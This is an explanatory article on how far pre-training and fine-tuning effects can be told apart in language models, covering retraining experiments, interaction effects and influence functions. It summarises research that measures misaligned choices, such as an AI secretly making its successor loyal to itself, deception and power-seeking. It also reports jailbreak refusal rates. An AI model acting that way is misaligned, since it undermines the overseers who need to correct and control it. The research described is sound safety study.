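# How far the effects of pre-training and fine-tuning can be told apart in a trained language model

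## What does it mean for a behaviour to come from pre-training or from fine-tuning?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train one in two broad phases. In pre-training, which comes first and uses by far the most data, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large text corpus, much of it collected from the web. Fine-tuning, also called post-training, covers all the later training on smaller, chosen data or on rewards, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Both phases change the same numbers inside the model, and those numbers contain no record of which phase is responsible when the finished model flatters a user, solves an equation or refuses to help. A developer who wants to remove a behaviour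 needs to know which phase it came from to choose between changing the corpus and changing the later training.

### How developers build a model

A model's weights are the numbers it uses as multipliers on every input, and they stay fixed once training ends. Activations are temporary values that the model computes, layer by layer, from its weights and one particular input on the way to a prediction.

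Training starts from random weights. The model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token, and the training program computes a loss, a single number for how wrong the predictions were. In pre-training the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The program then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and it moves every weight a small step the other way:

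new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Optimisers used in practice refine this rule but keep the same principle. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a 16-billion-weight model. Each pre-training update used 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so the full run of 7.1 trillion tokens took about 423,000 updates. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 128,896 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of about 11.8. By the end of pre-training the loss had fallen to roughly 1.7, which corresponds to a typical probability of 18% on the correct token.

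Few developers publish every stage of their training, but the Allen Institute for AI does. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and checkpoints for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights. The table compares the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model with Instella-MoE.

| Stage | Training material | Olmo 3 Think 7B | Instella-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Web pages, scientific papers, code, mathematics | 5.93 trillion tokens | 7.1 trillion tokens |
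| Mid-training | Selected text, worked problems, some instructions and reasoning | 100 billion tokens | about 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with mid-training data | 50 billion tokens | about 214 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with answers to imitate | 45.4 billion tokens (2.27 million examples) | about 2.9 million examples |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | 150,000 pairs | 150,000 pairs |
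| Reinforcement learning | Prompts whose answers earn a score | 104,869 prompts | 29,800 prompts |

The stages in the first three rows produce the base model. Mid-training uses the same next-token objective as pre-training but on a richer mixture of data, and the amount varies a good deal between developers. According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), Apple followed 6.3 trillion tokens of pre-training with 1 trillion of mid-training, and Nvidia followed 8 trillion with 1 trillion for Nemotron-4.

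Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict tokens, but the tokens now come from example answers to prompts. Olmo 3 Think's SFT used less than 1% as many tokens as its pre-training. Preference training gives the model two answers to one prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE both use direct preference optimisation (DPO) for this, with the better answers taken from a large Qwen model and the worse ones from a very small one. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, eight per prompt in Olmo 3. A checking program or a second model scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that score above the average for answers to the same prompt. The updates also get smaller. Instella-MoE's peak learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁴ in pre-training and 8 × 10⁻⁸ in preference training.

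Base models and fine-tuned models are less clearly separated than they appear in the table, because a base model of 2026 has usually been trained on some fine-tuning material already. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and reasoning traces into mid-training to prepare the model for later stages, and Liu and colleagues included data in the style of supervised fine-tuning in pre-training itself.

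### Cause, mechanism and timing

Before asking where a behaviour comes from, one needs a way to measure it. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour as a property of a model or its outputs that comes with a metric, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses. People tend to confuse three different questions about a behaviour's origin.

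One concerns cause, and it is a question about training runs that mostly never happened. A set of training data caused a behaviour to the extent that the behaviour would have been different without it. Write D for everything the model trained on, S for some part of D, and B for the measured behaviour, averaged over repeated runs. Then

effect of S on B = B(model trained on D) − B(model trained on D without S)

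S can be a single document, every refusal in the fine-tuning data, or a whole stage. The definition doesn't specify whether to delete S and train for less time or replace S with neutral text, and the two comparisons may give different results. The effect of S also depends on what else D contained, so the separate effects of two stages may not add up to their combined effect.

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) gives a fairly clean example. It applied the same supervised fine-tuning to a base model and to copies first mid-trained on up to 500 billion tokens. On a test of software repair, 4.1% of attempts by the model without mid-training failed because they filled its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, compared with 0.6% after 500 billion tokens of mid-training. Because the fine-tuning was the same, the difference comes from the mid-training, though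 this comparison alone doesn't show which of the mid-training documents mattered. A smaller controlled run, of 10 billion tokens, came closer to showing this. Adding records of code changes raised the share of files the model could rebuild exactly from about 1% to 30%.

The effect of training data depends on how developers use it. Ettinger and colleagues took a 7-billion-weight development model and trained it further on only the better answers from their preference pairs. Its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they used the same answers paired with worse ones, the score instead rose to 72.9. A claim that certain text improved a model is therefore incomplete without the training method.

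A behaviour's mechanism, meaning the weights, layers or patterns of activation that carry it out, is separate from its origin. The mechanism is a fact about the finished model, and a researcher could establish it while knowing nothing about the training. A common mistake is to infer the origin from the mechanism. Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that an explanation of one checkpoint can show which features drive an output, but not whether those features were already present in the earlier version or arrived with the latest round of training.

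Finally, timing refers to the checkpoint at which the behaviour first became visible. Ciaperoni and colleagues measure the behaviour at successive checkpoints and count a shift wherever it changes by more than a chosen threshold from one checkpoint to the next. In their invented example, three successive versions of a medical assistant recommend urgent care in 85%, 90% and 20% of emergencies. With a threshold of ten percentage points, only the drop from 90% to 20% counts as a shift.

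Sun and Dredze (2024) showed in *Amuro & Char* that when an improvement appears doesn't reliably indicate which stage of training caused it. They took checkpoints from throughout the pre-training of a 1-billion-weight OLMo model and tested each one before and after fine-tuning it. On some datasets the checkpoints never improved before fine-tuning, however long pre-training went on. But continued pre-training also improved the model in ways that appeared only after fine-tuning. Someone who looked only at when such an improvement appeared would wrongly attribute the effect of pre-training to fine-tuning.

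### One refusal, three answers

Take a request for help with something plainly harmful, which a present-day assistant declines.

The evidence on timing is fairly simple. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tested the released checkpoints of an OLMo model, from the base model to the final one, on 60 harmful prompts. The base model refused few of them, while the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning and every later checkpoint refused nearly all.

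In the same OLMo checkpoints, the mechanism behind refusal kept changing after supervised fine-tuning, although the behaviour on these prompts hardly changed. Researchers can find a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones, and then erase that direction while the model runs. A working refusal direction existed after supervised fine-tuning, and it pointed much the same way as the final model's. But erasing the direction removed far fewer refusals at that stage than after preference training. The paper cautions that the checkpoints differ in objective, data and optimisation history, so the comparison does not isolate the causal effect of any one stage.

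For cause, the natural suspects are the training examples that contain refusals. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think model trained on about 86,000 safety prompts in supervised fine-tuning, just under 4% of the total, and on about 12,000 in preference training. Its reinforcement learning data had no safety category, only instruction following, mathematics, coding and general chat. One would expect safety scores to rise in the first two of these stages and then level off. They did the reverse:

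| Olmo 3 Think 32B, % | After SFT | After DPO | After 750 steps of reinforcement learning | After 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests (HarmBench) | 66.5 | 69.7 | 73.5 | 89.7 |
| Refusals of a well-known jailbreak (DoAnythingNow) | 16.7 | 15.6 | 20.2 | 54.7 |
| Compliance with harmless requests that look harmful (WildJailbreak) | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 92.3 |

The last row suggests that the model became more ready to refuse in general, not just better at spotting harm. It is unclear why longer training on mathematics, code and chat would do this. Some of the chat prompts came from Tülu 3, an earlier open collection of instruction data that also supplied Olmo 3's safety prompts, so a few safety prompts may have been included. A second model graded the chat answers and may have rewarded refusals. The extra training may also have strengthened a tendency to refuse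 that the model had already learned from the safety examples. The scores are consistent with all of these explanations, and repeating the reinforcement learning without the suspect prompts could help distinguish them.

Refusals can also come partly from pre-training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports an experiment that built safety reflections into the pre-training of small models and then attacked the base models before any fine-tuning. Attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against the ordinary base model, and 2.92% and 1.01% of the time against two versions with reflections. Without pre-training, a model also could not read a request or write a refusal. The way Olmo 3 refuses also depends partly on the training of another company's model, DeepSeek R1, which wrote the answers to the safety prompts used in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning.

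This refusal became visible during supervised fine-tuning. It depends on a direction in the activations that later stages made more important, and it has causes in several stages of training.

### Why the history is hard to recover

The definition of cause requires a second training run, which is expensive because the corpus is so large. Training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, which is too much to spend on measuring the effect of one web page.

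Most outsiders could not attempt it anyway. Liu and colleagues note that the developers of most models with downloadable weights have disclosed their corpora and training recipes only in part or not at all, while those of the leading commercial systems withhold the weights too. Fine-tuning data is often just as secret. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that the released chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests, but could not analyse why because the developer had not published the model's alignment data or training procedure. The study therefore worked mainly with base models. Intermediate pre-training checkpoints, which Sun and Dredze needed for their comparison, are even rarer.

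Training runs can also differ by chance, because a random seed sets details such as the order of the data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that separate pre-training runs on the same data recipe produced models that refuse different prompts. Researchers who compare only one pair of runs can therefore mistake a chance difference for an effect of the data.

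Training also does not always follow a single path from random weights to finished model. Ettinger and colleagues made their final supervised fine-tuning checkpoint by averaging the weights of two runs with different learning rates, and they made the 32-billion-weight base model by merging two mid-training runs. Liu and colleagues merged three. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it has just written, so part of that stage's training data is a product of all the earlier stages.

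Every training stage updates the same weights. Instella-MoE scored 77.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after mid-training. The first round of long-context training lowered the score to 62.8, and a second round, heavy in mathematics and code, raised it to 81.5. The final weights do not store the effects of these three stages separately.

Researchers have developed several kinds of methods for working backwards from such a model. In retraining experiments, they train the model again with some of the data changed and measure the difference directly. Training data attribution is meant to avoid retraining by scoring individual training examples for their estimated effect on an output. These scores are often calculated with influence functions, which use gradients. Probes are small classifiers that test whether a model's activations contain information about a given property. Causal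 tracing copies activations from one run of a model into another to find the internal sites that change its output. Model diffing compares a base model with its fine-tuned version to find what changed inside.

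## What happens when researchers retrain models and vary each stage?

Researchers can measure the effect of one part of training by changing it, keeping everything else the same, and retraining the model. Any difference between the two models larger than the chance variation between runs is the effect of that change. Retraining requires no assumptions about how a model stores what it has learned, so researchers treat it as the standard for judging methods that need less compute. For instance, researchers who use gradients to estimate the influence of single training examples check their estimates by retraining without those examples.

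Comparing two training runs that differ in one way shows the effect of that difference only under the settings the runs share. For example, the mid-training experiment on software repair used the same fine-tuning throughout, so it could not show whether different fine-tuning would have made the effect of mid-training larger or smaller. Researchers have to vary both stages to find out.

### The two-by-two design

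The smallest experiment of this kind combines two versions of pre-training with two versions of fine-tuning, which gives four models. Pre-training, the expensive part, has to happen only twice, because copies of each base model can go through both kinds of fine-tuning. Suppose a developer pre-trains one model on an ordinary corpus and another on the same corpus plus some safety text, and then fine-tunes each with and without examples of refusals. The four models might refuse the following shares of harmful requests (the numbers are invented):

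| | Fine-tuning without refusals | Fine-tuning with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 5% | 60% |
| Corpus with safety text | 10% | 90% |

Write B(p, f) for the behaviour of the model with pre-training p and fine-tuning f, where 0 stands for the plain version of a stage and 1 for the version with the addition. The interaction is a difference of differences:

interaction = [B(1,1) − B(0,1)] − [B(1,0) − B(0,0)]

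In the example, the safety text adds 30 points when the fine-tuning contains refusals and 5 points when it does not, so the interaction is 25 points. The refusals add 80 points with the safety text and 55 without it, which gives the same 25-point difference. The interaction therefore comes from the combination and can't be assigned to either stage alone. If it were zero, the two effects would add up, and each stage would have a definite share of the result.

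The size of an interaction depends on the scale of measurement. If some text halves the rate of a behaviour from 40% to 20% under one kind of fine-tuning and from 10% to 5% under another, the interaction is 15 percentage points when measured by differences but zero when measured by ratios. If the text instead raises the rate under one kind of fine-tuning and lowers it under the other, there is an interaction on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order.

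### Why an interaction cannot be divided into shares

The developer in the example might want to know how much of the rise from 5% to 90% came from pre-training. The answer depends on which change is added to the plain recipe first. If the safety text is added first, it accounts for 5 points and the refusals for 80. If the refusals are added first, they account for 55 points and the safety text for 30. Both calculations use the same four models correctly and add up to 85 points, but each change's share differs between them by 25 points, the size of the interaction.

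A common remedy is to average over the possible orderings, which gives the Shapley value from game theory. Here it assigns 17.5 points to the safety text and 67.5 to the refusals. The calculation always produces an answer by splitting the interaction equally between the two, but the data don't support an equal split over any other. The average also doesn't predict what an experiment would show. Removing the safety text from the full recipe would produce a drop of 30 points, and adding it to the plain recipe would produce a gain of 5.

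Averaging works even less well for estimating the share due to pre-training as a whole. One of the four models would have to be fine-tuned from random weights, without pre-training, and such a model could not understand the questions. On a test with two options, it would still pick the harmful one about half the time by guessing, and under the formula, that 50% would count as behaviour produced by fine-tuning. In practice, researchers compare two kinds of pre-training, and their results concern the difference between them.

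Researchers have little theory for predicting how large an interaction will be, so for now they have to measure it case by case. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (2026) describes the interaction between pre-training and post-training data as still poorly understood.

### Swapping instruction data between two models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied where language models' cognitive biases come from. These biases are systematic departures from rational choice, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". The researchers took two base models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on two instruction collections: Tulu-2, which OLMo's developers had used, and Flan, which T5's developers had used.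 They call this cross-tuning. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, for twelve fine-tuning runs in total.

To score a bias, the researchers gave the model a neutral question and a version with something added to induce the bias. In one example, they asked how much of a company's testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. In the biased version, they first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A positive score means that the model is biased in the same direction as people usually are.

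Each finished model has a list of 32 such scores. If biases come mainly from the backbone (the base model), models with the same backbone should have similar lists whatever their instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues tested this with the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when every model is much closer to its own group than to the other group and is near 0 when the grouping is no better than arbitrary. Grouping the models by backbone gave 0.104, grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groupings averaged 0.014. A finer comparison, with a separate score for each test scenario, gave 0.066 for backbone and 0.034 for instruction data, both statistically significant.

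In this experiment, the backbone clearly mattered more than the instruction data, but grouping the models by either one gave only loose clusters. On average, the lists of two models with different backbones were about 12% further apart than those of two models with the same backbone. For instruction data, the difference was 4%.

Individual biases differ a good deal in how well they fit the overall result. The table gives averages over the three seeds.

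| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| In-group bias | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

The framing effect and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) depend on the pretrained model and hardly at all on the instruction data. In-group bias seems to depend on the combination of the two. Using Tulu-2 instead of Flan lowers it by 0.17 in OLMo but raises it by 0.30 in T5.

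However, that 0.47 may be mostly chance. The three T5 models trained on Flan with different seeds scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for in-group bias. The spread between seeds puts the standard error of this interaction at roughly 0.30, too large to rule out zero. An interaction is harder to measure than a simple comparison because it combines four noisy averages instead of two. Measuring it with the same precision takes twice as many runs for each average, or four times as many in total.

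Other biases vary as much. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 for negativity bias, although their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were almost identical at 0.45, 0.46 and 0.45. Anyone who trained only one of them could have reported a strong bias or none. Averaging over seeds helps somewhat. The mean scores over three seeds correlated at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5 with the scores of the versions the original developers released.

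Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pre-training is the main source of the biases, but their own figures for the base models complicate this. Before any fine-tuning, neither model showed much belief bias (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After fine-tuning on either dataset, OLMo's score was clearly negative and T5's was positive. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the backbone, but the bias appears only with fine-tuning. The researchers explain this by supposing that pre-training creates a latent bias, which fine-tuning makes visible. One could equally describe it as an interaction between the backbone and whether the model was fine-tuned.

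The word "pre-training" in that conclusion also covers more than the pre-training text. T5 has an encoder and a decoder, while OLMo has only a decoder. The models also differ in size, tokenizer and training objective. T5 was trained to fill in missing stretches of text, and OLMo to predict the next token. Any of these differences could make their biases differ, and the experiment changes all of them at once. It also includes only one pre-training run of each model, so a quirk of that run would count as an effect of the backbone.

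Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in six models that outside groups had built on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Those two backbones have much more similar architectures than the pair in the main experiment, which makes architecture a less likely explanation, but neither developer has released its pre-training corpus. In the main experiment, the researchers used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. This might have limited how far the instruction data could change the biases. The outside groups had fine-tuned all the weights, so their models help address that concern.

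Tulu-2 and Flan are both general-purpose collections, and nobody designed either one to create or remove cognitive biases. A dataset written for that purpose could well have influenced the biases more than the pretrained backbone did.

### Adding and removing text about AI

To isolate the effect of pre-training text, researchers have to pre-train the same architecture more than once. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 6.9 billion weights to test whether pre-training on text about misbehaving AI systems makes a model more likely to misbehave.

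Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. One model used the ordinary, unfiltered text. For another, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI, about 9% of the corpus, and replaced them with text from the remaining documents. Two more models trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same preference training.

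Each test question described a scenario with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers or users intend. In one scenario, the model designs its own successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself. Tice and colleagues based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of these questions and set aside another 1,503 to see whether the effects generalised.

The results depend heavily on the prompt. The abstract reports that positive documents cut misalignment from 45% to 9% in base models, and the corresponding model again scores 9% after fine-tuning. The later 9% was measured with a prompt that describes the model as helpful, honest and harmless, and the fine-tuned unfiltered model scores 34% with the same prompt. The base models' prompts said only that the model was an artificial intelligence. The closest prompt in the later tests is "You are an AI assistant",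 with which the unfiltered model scores 41%. The change of prompt therefore accounts for more than half of the unfiltered model's apparent improvement from 45% to 34%.

The table uses the closest match. Each gap is the difference between two models under the same prompts, and the interaction is the gap after fine-tuning minus the gap before it. The table also includes versions that the researchers trained on the synthetic documents only in mid-training, or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end.

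| Pre-training condition | Misaligned choices, base model | Misaligned choices, fine-tuned | Gap from unfiltered, base | Gap from unfiltered, fine-tuned | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | | | |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 31.4% | −13.8 | −9.6 | +4.2 |
| Negative documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | +6.1 | −14.2 | −20.3 |
| Negative, mid-training only | 67.2% | 46.8% | +22.5 | +5.8 | −16.7 |
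| Negative, at the end only | 73.5% | 47.5% | +28.8 | +6.5 | −22.3 |
| Positive documents throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | −35.5 | −28.6 | +6.9 |
| Positive, mid-training only | 6.0% | 20.2% | −38.7 | −20.8 | +17.9 |
| Positive, at the end only | 0.9% | 14.4% | −43.8 | −26.6 | +17.2 |

The effect of the positive documents mostly survives fine-tuning. The gap shrinks from 35.5 points to 28.6, but the model trained on these documents remains far less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Fine-tuning slightly raises that model's misalignment. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the safety examples used in fine-tuning, which dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous requests, and the test, which concerns deception and power-seeking by the AI itself.

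The model trained on negative documents throughout is the most misaligned of the original four as a base model, but after fine-tuning it is 14 points less misaligned than the unfiltered model. The same reversal occurs under all four prompts the researchers tried, by 8 to 16 points. On the questions with no matching documents, both models start at about 40%, and after fine-tuning the one trained on negative documents scores 19% and the unfiltered one 39%.

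Tice and colleagues suggest that plenty of early exposure to an undesirable behaviour makes that behaviour easier for later training to target, an idea they take from an experiment on toxic text. The table supports part of this. Fine-tuning removed 20 to 26 points from every model that had read negative documents, but less than 4 from the unfiltered model. The drop was large whether the documents came early or late, so early exposure does not seem necessary for it. The three models that read negative documents differ mainly in their starting scores. The two that read them late started 22 to 29 points above the unfiltered model and were still slightly above it after fine-tuning. The one that read them throughout started only 6 points above, so it ended below.

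The reason it started so low is unclear. It had been trained on about ten times as many negative documents as the late versions. Its misalignment fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of mid-training although the share of negative documents had not changed, which Tice and colleagues cannot explain. It also came from a separate pre-training run with the data in a different order, whereas the late versions shared the unfiltered model's run. With one run per condition, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

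These figures also show how averaging over orderings can mislead. Misalignment fell by 17.9 points between the unfiltered base model and the fine-tuned model with negative documents. The negative documents contributed a rise of 6.1 points if they are counted before fine-tuning, and a fall of 14.2 points if they are counted after it. The average, a fall of about 4 points, suggests a mild benefit, although the documents made the base model worse and the fine-tuned model much better.

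### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

Tice and colleagues had in mind an experiment from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). Li, Chen and colleagues pre-trained 1-billion-weight OLMo models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. They varied the forum's share of the corpus from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, with two runs for each mixture. They had the models continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups, and used an automatic classifier to score the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100.

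Besides fine-tuning, they tried two methods that don't change the weights. They prompted the model to produce respectful output, and they used steering, which finds directions in the activations that distinguish toxic from harmless text and pushes the activations away from toxicity during generation.

| What the researchers did after pre-training | Toxicity, clean corpus | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Difference |
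|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.4 | 49.5 | +8.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 | −3.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | −20.0 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | −17.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | −1.7 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | −11.4 |

In another reversal, the toxic text made the base model worse but every treated model better. The interaction is about −10 points for supervised fine-tuning and about −20 for DPO. After supervised fine-tuning, the toxic corpus has a final advantage of under 2 points, which is weak evidence with only two runs. The DPO results are firmer, and the gap was wider on a second set of prompts, where toxicity was 13.0 with the toxic text and 29.7 without it.

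Steering reduces general ability, which the researchers measured by the loss on ordinary web text. Strong steering raised the loss more in the model with 4chan data than in the clean one, so comparing the two at the same strength slightly favors the 4chan model. When the models are compared at similar loss, which is fairer, the 4chan model is still less toxic. Medium steering gives it a loss of 2.85 and a toxicity of 8.2, while strong steering gives the clean model a loss of 2.88 and a toxicity of 19.8.

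Li and colleagues explain this by how models represent rare topics. A model represents more concepts than its activations have independent directions, so the concepts' directions overlap. In very small test networks, they found that the direction for a rare type of sequence overlapped heavily with others, and that the overlap shrank as examples of that type became more common. In a model trained on little toxic text, the direction for toxicity would then overlap with those for other concepts, and steering the model away from it would disturb unrelated abilities. Consistent with this, simple classifiers could detect toxicity slightly more accurately from the activations of a model trained with 25% 4chan data. But the researchers did not vary the overlap separately from the data in the 1-billion-weight models, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

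With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the data came from 4chan, and it rose again beyond that. The definition of cause leaves open whether to delete data or replace it, and the researchers kept the amount of clean text constant so that a shortage of it could not explain any harm. As a result, the models with more toxic text also trained on more text overall, by up to about 28%, and some of the benefit could in principle come from the extra training.

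### Models that differ only when training continues

The base models in both of these experiments differed visibly before fine-tuning, but an interaction can also occur when they look the same. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a 1-billion-weight OLMo-2 model that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a single source, such as web pages, mathematics, or safety text made up of harmful scenarios with unsafe drafts and critiques of them. They then gave all six the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusals.

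At that point the copy with safety text and the copy with web text were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. The researchers then applied DPO on preference data about general helpfulness, which tends to reduce refusals. Refusal fell by 32.2 points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. The researchers call the 8.2-point difference between these losses "protection". Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task gave a similar result. Both copies reached about 59% accuracy on the task, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy.

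The last 500 million tokens of pre-training had no effect on refusal after supervised fine-tuning, but they did after the next round of training. A researcher who stopped after supervised fine-tuning would not have seen this effect.

The order of the training data also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, but in opposite orders. DPO lowered refusal by an average of 21 points across three benchmarks when the safety text came last, and by 36 points when it came first. Knowing what was in a model's pre-training data is therefore not enough to predict how the model will respond to fine-tuning.

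The effect shrinks when the safety text is a smaller share of the training data. Protection was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens of safety text followed 49 billion other tokens, 3.0 points when they followed about 500 billion, and 0.5 points when they followed 4 trillion. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, so a late addition would have to be much larger to have the same effect. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, which suggests that it kept a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to recognize harmful requests.

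### Cost, chance and scope

Each of the 6.9-billion-weight models in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 GPU hours from start to finish, or roughly $35,000. A two-by-two design with three pre-training runs per condition would cost about $210,000 at that size, or $16.5 million if each run cost the $2.75 million spent on Olmo 3 Think 32B. Few groups can pay for that, so the experiments use small models, few runs, or only the last part of pre-training. Geodesic Research, the Cambridge non-profit behind *Alignment Pretraining*, has since moved away from full pre-training runs. It found that mid-training gave much of the benefit and allowed work on larger models, and AI developers told it that changes to mid-training were easier to adopt. The move makes sense for improving models, but mid-training is an imperfect substitute for studying what pre-training does. Negative documents in mid-training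 left the fine-tuned model more misaligned than the unfiltered one, while the same kind of documents throughout left it less misaligned.

Repeated runs matter most at the stage under study, but that stage usually has the fewest. Itzhak and colleagues repeated only the fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues report three seeds, but only for fine-tuning and evaluation. The error bars in *Alignment Pretraining* reflect eight wordings of the test and don't measure variation between pre-training runs. Tice and colleagues point to evidence that training is fairly stable across seeds. However, other researchers have found that models from separate pre-training runs on the same data recipe refuse different prompts, so stability on one measure does not guarantee stability on another.

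A further weakness is the use of multiple-choice tests, since a model that picks an option in a short scenario may not act on it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same synthetic documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one version with positive documents, one with negative documents and one with neither, then gave all three the same reasoning training without any safety data. On the multiple-choice questions, the three versions scored in the expected order, though closer together than before. In conversations and in tasks where the model acts as an agent, the positive and negative documents had no consistently different effects. On one benchmark of concern for human well-being, the model trained with negative documents did better than the one trained with positive documents. In conversations, both generally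 did at least as well as the model trained with neither, so the presence of the topic may matter more than how the AI systems in the documents behave.

Even a large effect at one model size may not hold at another. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used mid-training to teach a 120-billion-weight model that unsafe behaviour belongs to a special quarantine context, marked by a newly invented token. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice inside that context and tested it outside, where it gave risky advice 21% of the time. A model with the same fine-tuning and prompts, but without the mid-training documents, did so 49% of the time. The improvement did not carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion weights from the same family, which O'Brien and colleagues take as a sign that the method is sensitive to details of the training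 configuration.

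## How are outputs traced to training examples, and how accurate is the tracing?

Retraining a model to measure the effect of each document in a billion-document corpus would take a billion training runs. Training data attribution instead uses an already trained model to calculate a score for each training example's effect on a chosen output, called the query. The most widely studied scores come from influence functions, which the statistician Frank Hampel introduced in 1974 and Koh and Liang applied to deep learning in 2017.

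### Deriving the influence function

Suppose a developer trains a model in a single stage on N examples. Write θ for the weights and L(z, θ) for the loss on example z. Training looks for the weights θ* that minimise the average loss:

J(θ) = (1/N) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)]

Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead. The minimum moves to a new point, θ(ε). The gradient is zero at any minimum, so

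∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The chain rule turns the movement of the weights into a change in the loss on the query q:

d L(q)/dε = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

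The influence score is therefore the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the example gradient. Adding a second copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing z to ε = −1/N. If the score is positive, another copy of z would lower the loss on the query and make that output more likely.

A model with two weights illustrates what the Hessian contributes. The model predicts a number as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error. Of its 100 training examples, 90 have inputs (1, 0) and ten have inputs (0, 1), so training sets each weight to the average target in its group. The Hessian has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The query is the prediction for the input (1, 1), which depends equally on both weights. We then pick one example from each group whose target is 1 above the model's prediction, and add a second copy of it to the training set.

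| | Example from the group of 90 | Example from the group of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Query gradient times example gradient | −1 | −1 |
| The same with the inverse Hessian between them | −1.11 | −10 |
| Estimated change in the prediction | +0.0111 | +0.1000 |
| True change after retraining | +0.0110 | +0.0909 |

Comparing only the gradients makes the two examples look equally influential, although the second has about eight times as much influence. The inverse Hessian corrects for this by accounting for how few other examples constrain the second weight. The estimates are still 1% and 10% too large because the formula assumes a very small change, and one more example in a group of ten is a larger change than that.

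### What the scores estimate in a large network

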